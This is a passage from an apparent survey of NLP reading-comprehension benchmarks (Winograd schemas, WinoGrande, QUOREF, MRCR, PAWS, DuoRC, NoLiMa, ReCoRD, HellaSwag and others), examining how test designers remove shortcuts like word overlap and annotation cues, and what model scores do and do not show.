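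The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter foresaw this in a February 2011 email to Davis, predicting that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem without addressing understanding. Kocijan and colleagues now agree that solving the schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". They write that it was a mistake to assume that a machine must resolve pronouns with everyday knowledge because people do. They also think the schemas cover too little. For example, only one involves reasoning about what people know of each other's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming. They concede that a system that solves the existing schemas would probably also solve schemas on new topics.

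The set is narrow even as a test of coreference. The antecedent always appears in the same sentence as the pronoun or the one before, so the set omits cases like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home," where the text never names who "they" are. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) compares schemas to pronouns in ordinary text.

### WinoGrande and its filter

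Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) set the record of 90.1% but suspected that models were exploiting cues the schema writers had missed, so they built a larger and harder set, *WinoGrande*. They paid online workers to write twin sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, to keep the topics varied. Three other workers checked each item, and 53,000 of the 77,000 passed.

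The team then applied adversarial filtering, which means keeping only items that a chosen model fails to see through. Their algorithm, AfLite, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the items, and discard those items.
2. Use this model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on the embeddings of 10,000 random items, and have each one predict the answers to the rest.
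4. For each item, calculate the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 items with the highest shares, or fewer if fewer reach 75%.
6. Repeat from step 3 until a round removes fewer than 500 items or too few remain to train on.

The filter left 12,282 items. In one pair it removed, William could climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues explain that matching a negative word with a negative description gives the answer. In a pair it kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other.

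The filter removes items that are easy for RoBERTa, regardless of why they are easy. A person would solve the climbing item by knowing that weak climbers choose easy walls, which is the kind of everyday knowledge the schemas are meant to test. If RoBERTa used such knowledge to solve some items, its embeddings could encode the answers, and the filter would remove good items along with flawed ones.

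After training on about 41,000 other items, many of which the filter had rejected, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test items, while people scored 94.0%. When given only the words close to the blank, the model scored 50.0%, so local word associations were no longer enough. RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the original schemas after training on the same data.

Filtering also weakened the paired design, because it often removed only one sentence of a pair. Sakaguchi's team put the share of items without a twin at about a third, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Those items have no second sentence with the opposite answer to offset a preference for the most recent noun. Some items were also flawed before filtering. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the ____ were square, which gives away the answer because the sentence has already called the tablecloths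 square.

WinoGrande remained hard for about two years, until a fine-tuned system called UNICORN reached about 91% in 2021. For general-purpose models, *WinoWhat* (2025) cites 87.5% for GPT-4 when prompted with a few examples and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model from 2024. People score 94%, which left little room to separate better systems.

### Scoring by pairs

When a dataset keeps both twins, a stricter scoring rule can award a point only if a system gets both sentences right. A system that ignores the changed word gives the same answer twice, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50% by item but 0% by pair. Random guessing scores 50% by item and 25% by pair. The rule applies half of the test that Harding and Sharadin proposed, namely that the answer should change when something relevant changes.

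In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rescored a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande in this way. They also checked for leftover cues by giving it incomplete sentences that nobody should be able to solve. In one version they deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still chose between the same two candidates.

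| What the model saw | Winograd, by item | Winograd, by pair | WinoGrande, by item | WinoGrande, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Chance level | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The score in the top row drops by ten points. The original schemas gave 136 pairs, or 272 sentences, so the two scores correspond to 28 wrong answers and 28 failed pairs. Each wrong answer was therefore in a different pair, which means that in about a fifth of the pairs the model chose the same candidate for both sentences even though the crucial word had changed.

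The model scored well above chance on incomplete sentences from the original schemas, so some of those schemas must contain cues. It scored much closer to chance on incomplete sentences from WinoGrande, which suggests that the filter had removed most such cues.

Elazar and colleagues then asked how much the models knew before any training on schemas. They filled in the right noun and left the changed word blank, as in "because the trophy is too ____", with "large" and "small" as the options. On WinoGrande, all six models scored below the 25% expected by chance when graded by pair. The best, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 58.7% by item and 20.8% by pair, which means it chose the same word for both nouns in about three-quarters of the pairs.

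They concluded that the models performed at random and that most of the apparent progress came from fine-tuning. That is fair for WinoGrande, but on the original schemas ALBERT-xxlarge scored 57.6% by pair, more than twice the chance level. They gave this result less weight because those schemas contain cues. The models also date from 2018 and 2019, so the experiment is weak evidence about the much larger ones that followed.

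### Coreference in longer passages

A schema is only one or two sentences long, but a reader of ordinary text has to keep track of people and things over whole paragraphs. *QUOREF* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tests this with more than 24,000 questions on 4,700 paragraphs from Wikipedia. About 40% of the paragraphs are film plots, which mention many characters. The answers are spans of text, as in SQuAD.

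Paid workers looked for two or more expressions in a paragraph that referred to the same thing, and wrote a question that required linking them. In one plot, a group keeps a toucan and nicknames it "Amigo". When the authorities come for "the bird", Liz hides "him" in her dress. A reader has to link "him" to "the bird", "the toucan" and then "Amigo" to name the character who hides in Liz's dress.

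As the workers wrote questions, a BERT model trained on SQuAD tried to answer them, and the workers could submit only the questions it got wrong. The model followed obvious word overlap and was not good at coreference, so this rule pushed workers away from questions that word matching could solve. AfLite discards finished items, while this method lets the writer see the problem and try again.

Dasigi and colleagues examined 100 of the questions and judged that 78 required resolving coreference. The other 22 could be answered using shortcuts. For example, one paragraph says that "the city was bombed" and names only one city, Bristol, so a system can answer "Which city was bombed?" just by recognizing city names.

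At release, the best model, XLNet, scored 70.5 F1, while people scored 93.4. Part of that gap arises because about 10% of the test questions have several separate spans as their answer, and XLNet could give only one span. The human score is also generous, because it comes from the researchers' own answers to 400 questions.

Some of the questions the models answered correctly may not have needed coreference either. After BERT was trained on Quoref, the answer was the first or most frequently mentioned entity in the paragraph for 51% of the questions it got right and 12% of those it got wrong. XLNet showed almost the same pattern. This difference could come from a preference for the main character, or from real skill at coreference if main characters are easier to track.

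### What "multi-round co-reference resolution" tests

Developers of current models often report results on MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a long-context test whose name suggests coreference. It first appeared in Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. Mai and Attia describe OpenAI's version in *HELM Long Context*. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short texts, such as a poem about tapirs. Several of the requests are identical. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the replies, such as the second poem about tapirs, and put a given string of random characters in front of it.

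If the string is missing, the score is zero. Otherwise a program measures how closely the output matches the right poem, character by character. A model can therefore earn some credit for reproducing the wrong poem about tapirs, and it loses some for copying the right one with errors.

The hardest common version has eight identical requests in a conversation of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) reports scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. Soon afterwards, according to the website CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%.

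*Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, takes the name literally and describes MRCR as a test of the ability to "resolve co-references". The test involves coreference only in a loose sense. A phrase like "the second poem about tapirs" refers to something earlier in the conversation, but it identifies its target completely. The model has to find the identical requests, count them and copy a text, without choosing between antecedents by what makes sense, as it must with the trophy and the suitcase. Mai and Attia class the test as retrieval, and Meta's *Muse Spark* page lists it under "Long context".

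The scores also fit this interpretation better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half of what its predecessor did, and an update is unlikely to have made the model so much worse at working out what words refer to.

*StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a newer benchmark, from the research institute Ai2, that comes closer to testing coreference in long documents. It tests whether models keep track of characters and objects as their circumstances change. If John gives Mary a knife just before a murder, a reader needs to remember who has it. To do that, the reader must connect later mentions of Mary with the person who took the knife, and keep associating the knife with her. Researchers who study models' internals call this association entity binding.

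### Pronouns without a clear antecedent

All the tests described so far assume that every question has a right answer. But in ordinary writing, a pronoun sometimes has two equally good antecedents, and a careful reader notices the ambiguity. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can both resolve a reference when the sentence makes it clear and say when it is ambiguous.

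One study tested models on 1,930 short sentences from an existing dataset, about half of them ambiguous. "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question" counts as clear, since the person with a question is usually the one who writes. "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon" counts as ambiguous, because either woman could be the one moving. The models received each sentence with a question such as "Who wanted to ask a question?", with or without a hint that the answer might be unclear.

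| Test-taker and prompt | Right person, clear sentences | Ambiguity noticed, ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to answer "Ambiguous" where that applies | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o, same instruction | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| o3, same instruction | 41.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether the context resolves the ambiguity | 5.2% | 99.6% |
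| People, on a five-point scale | 76.8% | 78.5% |

When given only the question, Llama 3.1 nearly always named someone, and GPT-4o did so for about three-quarters of the ambiguous sentences. Telling the models to watch for ambiguity barely affected Llama 3.1, but it led GPT-4o to call clear sentences ambiguous too. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did no better. Shore and colleagues conclude that models can work out who a pronoun refers to and can detect ambiguity, but cannot do both at once.

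GPT-4o could still distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones to some extent. It named the right person in 41.9% of the clear sentences. If it had answered "ambiguous" equally often for both kinds, 83.4% of the time, it could have named the right person in at most 16.6% of the clear ones.

The comparison with people is also uneven because people and models had different answer options. People could answer "definitely" or "probably" for either person, or "mostly ambiguous", while the models, once told about ambiguity, had to choose between a name and "ambiguous". In the table, a "probably" for the right person counts as correct when the sentence is clear, and any "probably" counts as noticing the ambiguity when the sentence is ambiguous. Someone who always answered "probably" could therefore score 100% on both kinds of sentence. If only "definitely" counts as correct, people score 50.9%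 on the clear sentences, not far above GPT-4o's 41.9%.

The models also did worse on clear sentences about women than on those about men. Using the same five-point scale as people, GPT-4o gave the expected "definitely" answer for 52.3% of the clear sentences with men's names and pronouns, but only 34.9% of those with women's. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 47.9% and 29.3%, while people's scores for the two groups differed by less than four percentage points. Each sentence mentions people of only one gender, so gender gives no clue to the antecedent and should have made no difference.

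Shore's team suspect that training causes the overconfidence, because the usual scoring rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for admitting doubt. Winograd schemas are scored the same way. If a schema were ambiguous by mistake, a system that answered "it could be either" would get no credit, even though it would be right.

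## Questions built to require recognising paraphrase

When a question repeats the passage's words, a system can often answer it by matching those words, without understanding them. Test designers have tried to prevent this in two ways. Some write questions in words that the passage does not use, so that matching finds nothing. Others reuse the passage's words in a sentence with a different meaning, so that matching gives the wrong answer.

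### Measuring word overlap

The usual measure is the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage:

overlap = question words found in the passage / all words in the question

In the umbrella story, "What did Tom borrow?" has four words, and only "Tom" is in the passage, so its overlap is 1/4, or 0.25. "Who came back that evening?" has an overlap of 4/5, or 0.8, since only "who" is missing. High overlap helps a system find the relevant part of the passage, but answering may still require coreference, as it does for the second question.

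Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, used this measure to separate SQuAD questions with an overlap of 0.3 or less from the rest. On one set of held-out questions, the smaller version of BERT scored 81.1 F1 on the low-overlap questions and 88.4 on the rest. On another set the gap was much smaller, 82.0 against 84.8. One low-overlap question was "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" According to the passage, the iPod has been accepted as a business device besides being a respected entertainment device. BERT answered "entertainment", which the question had ruled out. It apparently failed to connect "recreational" with "entertainment", or "aside from" with "besides".

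The team then made 70,000 extra training questions by substituting synonyms for words that the questions shared with the passage. Some were badly worded ("How many text file remain classified?"), but training on the extra questions raised the smaller BERT's exact match on the second set's low-overlap questions from 70.9% to 73.6% and barely changed its score on the other questions. A larger BERT gained only half a point on low-overlap questions and lost more than a point on the rest.

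Questions with low overlap can also be hard for reasons other than paraphrase. In *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019) examined answerable questions with low overlap from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that adds questions the passage does not answer. Their overlap measure was different and gave rare words more weight. Of 100 questions that two BERT models and an older system all got wrong, 57 required common sense and 33 involved synonyms (a question could count as both). Of 100 that all three got right, 65 involved neither. Apparently, a question can have low overlap with the whole passage and still closely match the one sentence that matters.

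Kwon and colleagues also found that answerable questions became harder as overlap fell, while unanswerable ones became harder as it rose. One would expect this if the models treated shared words as a sign that the passage contains an answer.

### Two accounts of the same film

*DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018) lowered overlap by having different people write the text and the question. The dataset uses 7,680 pairs of plot summaries. Each pair describes the same film, with one summary from Wikipedia (580 words on average) and one from the film database IMDb (926 words). Paid workers read the shorter summary and wrote questions and answers. Two to three weeks later, a mostly different group answered the same questions from the longer summary, which the question writers had not seen.

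This gave the benchmark two parts, one with 85,773 questions answered from the same summary and one with 100,316 answered from the other summary, for a total of 186,089. The second part is larger because some films are remakes. Their Wikipedia plots were nearly the same as the originals', so the team reused the questions with both IMDb versions.

One question about the film *Twelve Monkeys* is "Who gives Cole a handgun?" The shorter summary mentions Jose, "who gives Cole a handgun", so all five words of the question match. In the longer one, Jose approaches Cole with orders and "hands him a revolver". Only "Cole" and "a" match, so the question's overlap with the sentence falls from 1 to 0.4. A reader has to recognise that handing someone a revolver is a way of giving him a handgun (paraphrase) and that "him" is Cole (coreference).

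Another question is what Peters has with him aboard the plane. The shorter summary states that he is on the plane with the virus. The longer one introduces Dr. Peters and later says that "the man" goes through airport screening and persuades security about his biological samples. Besides handling the rewording, which is the easiest part, a reader of the longer summary needs coreference to identify the man, common sense to infer that someone who clears airport security can board a plane, and multi-sentence inference to combine these details.

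Saha's team tested BiDAF, a neural network from 2016 that selects a span of text. The scores below are for a version trained on both halves.

| | Answers from the same summary | Answers from the other summary |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of content words shared with the plot, as a share of the question | 38% | 21% |
| Questions where the plot contains the key names and phrases of both question and answer | 58.8% | 12.3% |
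| Sentences needed to cover those names and phrases | 1.51 | 2.47 |
| F1 where the reference answer is a span of the plot | 61.5 | 39.3 |
| F1 on all questions | 54.0 | 24.3 |

The paper's abstract contrasts an F1 of 37.42 on DuoRC with 86 on SQuAD. The lower figure covers both halves of DuoRC and includes answers that the workers phrased themselves, which BiDAF could not produce because it only copies spans. When questions were answered from the same summary they were written from and the answer was a span, BiDAF scored 61.5. Much of the drop from SQuAD is therefore not caused by using a passage by a second author.

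The gap between the halves is a better measure of what the second author adds, but it has several causes. Length seems to be a minor one. When the team cut the longer plots to a passage around the right answer, about as long as the shorter plots, F1 was only 4.3 points higher than with their usual method of selecting relevant sentences. The effect of having to combine more sentences is harder to separate from that of rewording, since both increase together.

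The answers are a more serious problem. The second group of workers marked 13% of the questions as unanswerable from the longer summary. The two versions had the same answer for 40.7% of the questions, answers that shared some words for about 21%, and answers with no words in common for 37.8%. Sometimes both answers are valid, as when one worker says that Jane worked at "Bloomberg" and another says "New York City". Other differences look like mistakes. When asked who leads the miners in the western *Pale Rider*, one worker correctly named Hull Barret, but the worker with the longer plot named Coy LaHood, whose thugs attack the miners' camp. A system that answered "Hull Barret" from the longer plot would therefore get no credit.

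These figures allow a rough estimate of the highest achievable score. Scoring the first group's answers against the second group's would give an F1 of at least 41 (the identical answers) and at most about 62 (full credit for partial matches as well). BiDAF's 24.3 looks poor against that range, but less so than against 100. Saha and colleagues did not report a human score to check this estimate against.

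A correct answer may also be a guess. The question "James Cole is a prisoner living in a subterranean shelter beneath what city?" shares 10 of its 13 words with a sentence in the shorter summary. The longer summary omits the shelter but has the characters travel to Philadelphia, and the worker guessed that city. A system could make the same guess by looking for the name of a city.

### Same words, different meaning

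"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe opposite journeys. A program that only compares words will wrongly classify them as paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a set of 108,463 pairs with this kind of overlap, only some of which are paraphrases.

They were responding to a weakness in Quora Question Pairs, the set of about 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora that GLUE uses to test paraphrase. Only about 1,000 of its pairs contain the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on this set does little to teach a model that word order matters.

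The team made new pairs from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences by two methods:

- **Word swapping.** A program labels each word or phrase by type, such as adjective or place name, and lets items of the same type trade places. A language model then picks the most natural-sounding result. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"
- **Back translation.** A program translates a sentence into German and back into English, which tends to preserve the meaning but change the order or a few words. The team added this method because most swaps change the meaning and they wanted more true paraphrases. They used it only for Wikipedia sentences, since the swapped Quora pairs were less lopsided and translation programs handled Quora questions poorly.

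Five people judged each pair, and the team kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed. In one pair, one question asked why the music of the 20th century is so different from that of the 21st, and the other swapped the two centuries. The team dropped this pair because only three of the five raters said that the meaning had changed.

BERT trained on the Quora pairs scored 90.5% on other Quora pairs but 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. It was doing little more than answering "paraphrase" every time, which would have scored 31.3%, the share of those PAWS pairs that are paraphrases. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored about 69%.

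A much simpler model scored 83.2% on the ordinary Quora test using only single words and pairs of adjacent words, which capture almost no sentence structure. BERT scored 90.5%, only about seven points higher.

When the team added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT rose to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on Quora. The simple model went from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS. BERT could evidently use word order, though the original task had not required it, whereas the simple model had no way to represent it.

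It is less clear how general the new skill was. Word swapping and back translation leave different patterns in the text, and a model might learn those patterns instead of the meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested DIIN, one of the stronger models, on Wikipedia pairs after training it on Quora pairs. On a 100-point measure combining precision and recall, it scored 46.0 with no PAWS training, 70.5 after training on PAWS pairs from Quora, and 92.9 after training on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia. The PAWS pairs from Quora therefore produced about half the improvement that the pairs from Wikipedia did.

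### Larger models and longer training

BERT's poor result on PAWS came from the smaller of its two versions. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared models of different sizes after one and six passes through the Quora training data, without training them on any PAWS pairs. They measured reliance on word overlap as accuracy on pairs where shared words suggest the right answer, minus accuracy on pairs where they suggest the wrong one. A model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 100 (100 minus 0).

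| Model | Passes | Quora pairs | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, not paraphrases | Reliance on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 89.4% | 93.7% | 9.3% | 84.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 89.1% | 95.0% | 19.0% | 76.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 91.6% | 90.1% | 21.9% | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 91.9% | 94.8% | 23.9% | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA base | 1 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 17.5% | 71.8 |
| ELECTRA large | 1 | 90.8% | 98.4% | 23.9% | 74.5 |
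| ELECTRA base | 6 | 91.8% | 89.5% | 35.1% | 54.4 |
| ELECTRA large | 6 | 92.5% | 93.7% | 42.0% | 51.7 |

Scores on the ordinary Quora pairs varied by about three points across the table, while accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 9.3% to 42.0%. Someone comparing models by their ordinary Quora scores would hardly have noticed how much they differed on the misleading pairs.

Longer training reduced the reliance on overlap in every case. The effect of size was less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The larger model always did better on the misleading pairs, but in two of the four comparisons it improved even more on the easy ones, so its measured reliance went up. Even the best model got only 56.6% of all the pairs right, less than it would have scored by always answering "not a paraphrase".

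The trend was much stronger in natural language inference. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". The smaller RoBERTa got 9.7% of such misleading pairs right after one pass, while the larger one got 92.4% right after six.

Bandel and colleagues had workers rewrite 365 SQuAD 2.0 questions to share more words with the passage, then tested whether models could tell which were answerable. On the unanswerable questions, the smaller ELECTRA model was 53.7% accurate after one training pass, and the larger was 71.4% accurate. Five more passes added only about a percentage point. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers noted that they did most of the work two years before publication.

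### Removing word matches from long texts

Word overlap became a problem again when developers began to test models on very long texts. In the popular needle-in-a-haystack test, a tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a mass of irrelevant text and asks about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes almost all of these matches. About 7% of the words in its questions also appear in the needle, compared with about 90% in the original test.

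In one of their needles, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, so the item tests world knowledge as well as recognition of related meaning. To allow for this, the team first tested each model on short texts. GPT-4o scored 99.3% there, which shows that it had the knowledge. In texts of 32,000 tokens, made from pieces of books, it scored 69.7%. At that length, 11 of the 13 models in the main comparison scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4.1, which the team added later, scored 79.8%.

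When the question instead named the opera house, Llama 3.3 70B remained almost perfect at 32,000 tokens, so length alone was not the obstacle. Modarressi and colleagues blame the attention mechanism, which models use to decide which earlier words are relevant. It easily matches a repeated word but can miss a related one in a long text. Adding an irrelevant sentence that contained the word "Dresden" lowered scores further. Reasoning at length before answering helped only partly. On the ten hardest combinations of needle and question, OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens.

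Small models still have this difficulty. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. Both models stayed above 75% at 32,000 tokens on a task that required finding the relevant document among others. The paper's method, which adjusts how a model represents the positions of words, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%. This adjustment does not add facts such as where an opera house is, so at least some of the original failures were failures to find the needle.

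*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) adapts NoLiMa to check whether a right answer comes from the text. It includes newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and texts of up to a million characters. A model must give the answer and the numbers of the lines that support it. For example, if one line says that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish, the model must answer "Stuart" and cite that line.

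In some versions, a second sentence gives the missing fact. Models often cited only part of the evidence here, but this isn't necessarily a reading failure, because a model that has already learned what brandade contains can answer without the second sentence. In other versions, the second sentence contradicts common knowledge, so a model has to rely on the text. Banerjee and colleagues found a wider gap in these versions between how often models gave the right answer and how often they also cited the right lines.

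## Questions built to require common sense and world knowledge

Several benchmarks deliberately ask for knowledge that the passage leaves out.

Some of the knowledge these questions require is world knowledge, meaning particular facts, such as that Philadelphia is a city or that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden. Someone who lacks these facts can still be an excellent reader. The rest is common sense, such as the expectation that an umbrella keeps hair dry.

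Questions that test common sense and questions that test world knowledge pose the same problem for a test-maker, because the answer depends on a premise that is in neither the passage nor the question. The test-maker has to show that a system needs that premise to answer correctly. A system may succeed without it because the other options are absurd, or because the same question and answer appeared in its training data.

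A model may also answer correctly because it gives the same answer to many questions and that answer is sometimes right. Kwon and colleagues had BERT complete sentences of the form "A can be made of B" for 100 different things, and "wood" was among its top ten predictions for most of them. A model that answers "wood" for both tables and butter would look knowledgeable on a test with many questions about furniture.

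One check is to give the system the missing knowledge and see whether it then succeeds. Kwon's team took the hardest SQuAD questions, which all three of their systems had failed, and rewrote them to include the relevant everyday knowledge. The larger BERT model then answered 56% of them correctly. But the rewriting may also have made the questions look more like the answer sentences, and the team had no comparison to rule this out.

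### Asking about what the text leaves out

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *ReCoRD*, took their questions from journalists. The opening of a news article usually sums up the event and the later paragraphs add details, so someone who has read the opening can often work out a name missing from a later sentence. The team made items as follows:

1. Take the opening paragraphs of a CNN or Daily Mail article, together with its bullet-point summary, as the passage.
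2. From the rest of the article, pick sentences that share no three-word sequence with the passage and name only people, places or things that the passage mentions.
3. Replace one of the names with a blank.
4. Discard every item that a reading-comprehension model of the time answers correctly.
5. Discard every item that a paid worker gets wrong. For test items, two workers have to get it right.

Step 4 reduced 770,000 items to 244,000, and 120,730 remained at the end. In one of the remaining items, the passage reports a lawsuit alleging that Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven" copies the song "Taurus". The incomplete sentence says that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" sound almost identical to portions of "X". Zhang and colleagues explain that a reader needs to know that similar songs probably have parts that sound alike. However, "Taurus" is the only other song in the passage, so a system that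 looks for another song title will also find the answer.

The team judged that 75 of 100 sampled items required common sense and only 3 could be answered by recognizing a paraphrase. The filter in step 4 partly explains the low paraphrase count, but it doesn't explain the high common-sense count, since a model can fail an item for many reasons, including a flaw in the item itself. Workers correctly answered only about half of the items that passed the filter.

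For *Cosmos QA*, Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had workers read paragraphs from personal blogs and write questions about causes, effects, likely facts, and what would have happened otherwise. One blogger needs someone else to dress them every morning, tie their shoes and put their hair up, and the question asks for a possible reason. The paragraph never mentions a disability, but the reader should choose "The writer has a physical disability" over a dislike of effort or a lack of skill with hair.

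Three other workers answered each question and reported whether it needed common sense and whether they could have answered it without the paragraph. For 2,369 questions, at least two workers chose the right answer, but at least one thought the question didn't need common sense or could be answered without the paragraph. Huang's team kept these questions but replaced the right option with "None of the above".

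People often miss cues that a machine can exploit. A fine-tuned BERT scored 67.1% on the full items. Removing the question lowered its score by less than 3 points, to 64.5%, while removing the paragraph lowered it by about 11, to 55.9%. With only the four options, it scored 40.3%, against a chance level of 25%. The team's explanation for the smaller drop is that most questions ask something like what happened next, which a model can guess from the paragraph and the options.

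*Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) introduced QuAIL, which also tests whether a system can recognise when neither the text nor common sense settles a question. The set has about 15,000 questions on 800 texts from fiction, news, blogs and personal stories. Each question has four options, one of which is always "not enough information", and a label for the kind of reasoning it is supposed to need.

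In one of the stories, three hunters kill a beast at night. It has bitten one of them, Ranur, and the eldest hunter then shoots Ranur through the heart. A reader can find the colour of the beast's fur (black) in the text, but has to infer how long Ranur took to die (he probably died instantly). A reader can't tell what the other hunters did with his body, so the right answer to that question is "not enough information".

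BERT, the best system at 55.9% overall, unexpectedly did no worse on questions about what the text implies than on questions about what it states. For example, it got 63.8% of the questions about how long events last right, and 55.8% of the plain factual ones. A simple program that only averages the meanings of words got 65.9% of the unanswerable questions right, compared with 54.2% for BERT, although the program's overall score of 22.1% was below chance. Rogers and colleagues suspect that the average of all the words in a long text is so generic that it resembles the phrase "not enough information". When a linguist reworded 556 questions to remove easy cues, BERT's accuracy fell by 17 points.

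### Wrong endings written by a machine

When people write wrong answers, they leave patterns that a model can learn. To avoid this, the 2018 benchmark SWAG used wrong answers written by a language model. Each question gave the caption of a moment in a video and four possible next captions, one of them real. BERT soon reached 86.7%, close to the human score of 88%, but it had learned to recognize the language model's style. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% when they hid the first caption and showed only the four options.

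They responded with better machine writing and a stronger filter. WinoGrande's filter discards whole items, whereas this one replaces wrong answers:

1. Take the start of a video description or a how-to article, with its real continuation.
2. Have GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, write many other continuations.
3. Split the items at random into two parts, and train BERT on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
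4. In the other part, replace the generated endings that BERT easily spots with new ones.
5. Repeat with a new split until BERT's accuracy stops falling.
6. Show the results to people, and replace any wrong ending that they find realistic.

In one item, a woman is outside trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In another item, about driving, a wrong ending advises stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds. The sentence is fluent, but anyone who has been in a car knows the advice is wrong.

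With three-sentence endings for the how-to articles, BERT could still pick the real one about half the time after filtering, because longer texts contain more giveaways. The team settled on two-sentence endings, which lowered BERT's accuracy to about 40%, while people found the items almost trivial.

| Benchmark | Questions | Chance | People | Best system at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (2018) | 120,730 | 19.1 F1 | 91.7 F1 | 46.7 F1 |
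| Cosmos QA (2019) | 35,588 | 25% | 94.0% | 68.4% |
| HellaSwag (2019) | about 70,000 | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% |
| QuAIL (2020) | about 15,000 | 25% | agreement only | 55.9% |

The systems in the last column are BERT and its contemporaries, so readers can infer little from those scores about current models. Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, had reached 92% on HellaSwag by 2025. By then developers routinely used the benchmark to compare models, and *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) argued that they should stop.

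The team had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check all 10,042 questions in the most widely used part of HellaSwag, and gave it the official answers. It found another ending just as good in 21.1% of the questions, disagreed with the official answer in 3.7%, and found no sensible ending in 4.1%. It also rated 39.7% of the question texts ungrammatical and found at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5% of the questions. Only 4.9% of the questions passed as high quality.

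That last figure is too harsh. Wrong endings are supposed to make little sense, though the critics would reply that they should clash with the situation without being gibberish by themselves. Claude also rejected the grammar of 95.7% of the question texts from videos, many of which stop mid-sentence because the endings complete the sentence. In a smaller check in 2023, Edwin Chen had found errors in 36% of 300 questions.

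The more telling experiment removed the question and showed models only the endings. Where the question had included the first words of the ending's sentence, models saw those too. If the endings gave no clue, a model would be guessing and would repeat its original answer about a quarter of the time. On average, the models repeated it 68% of the time. Replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, had much the same effect.

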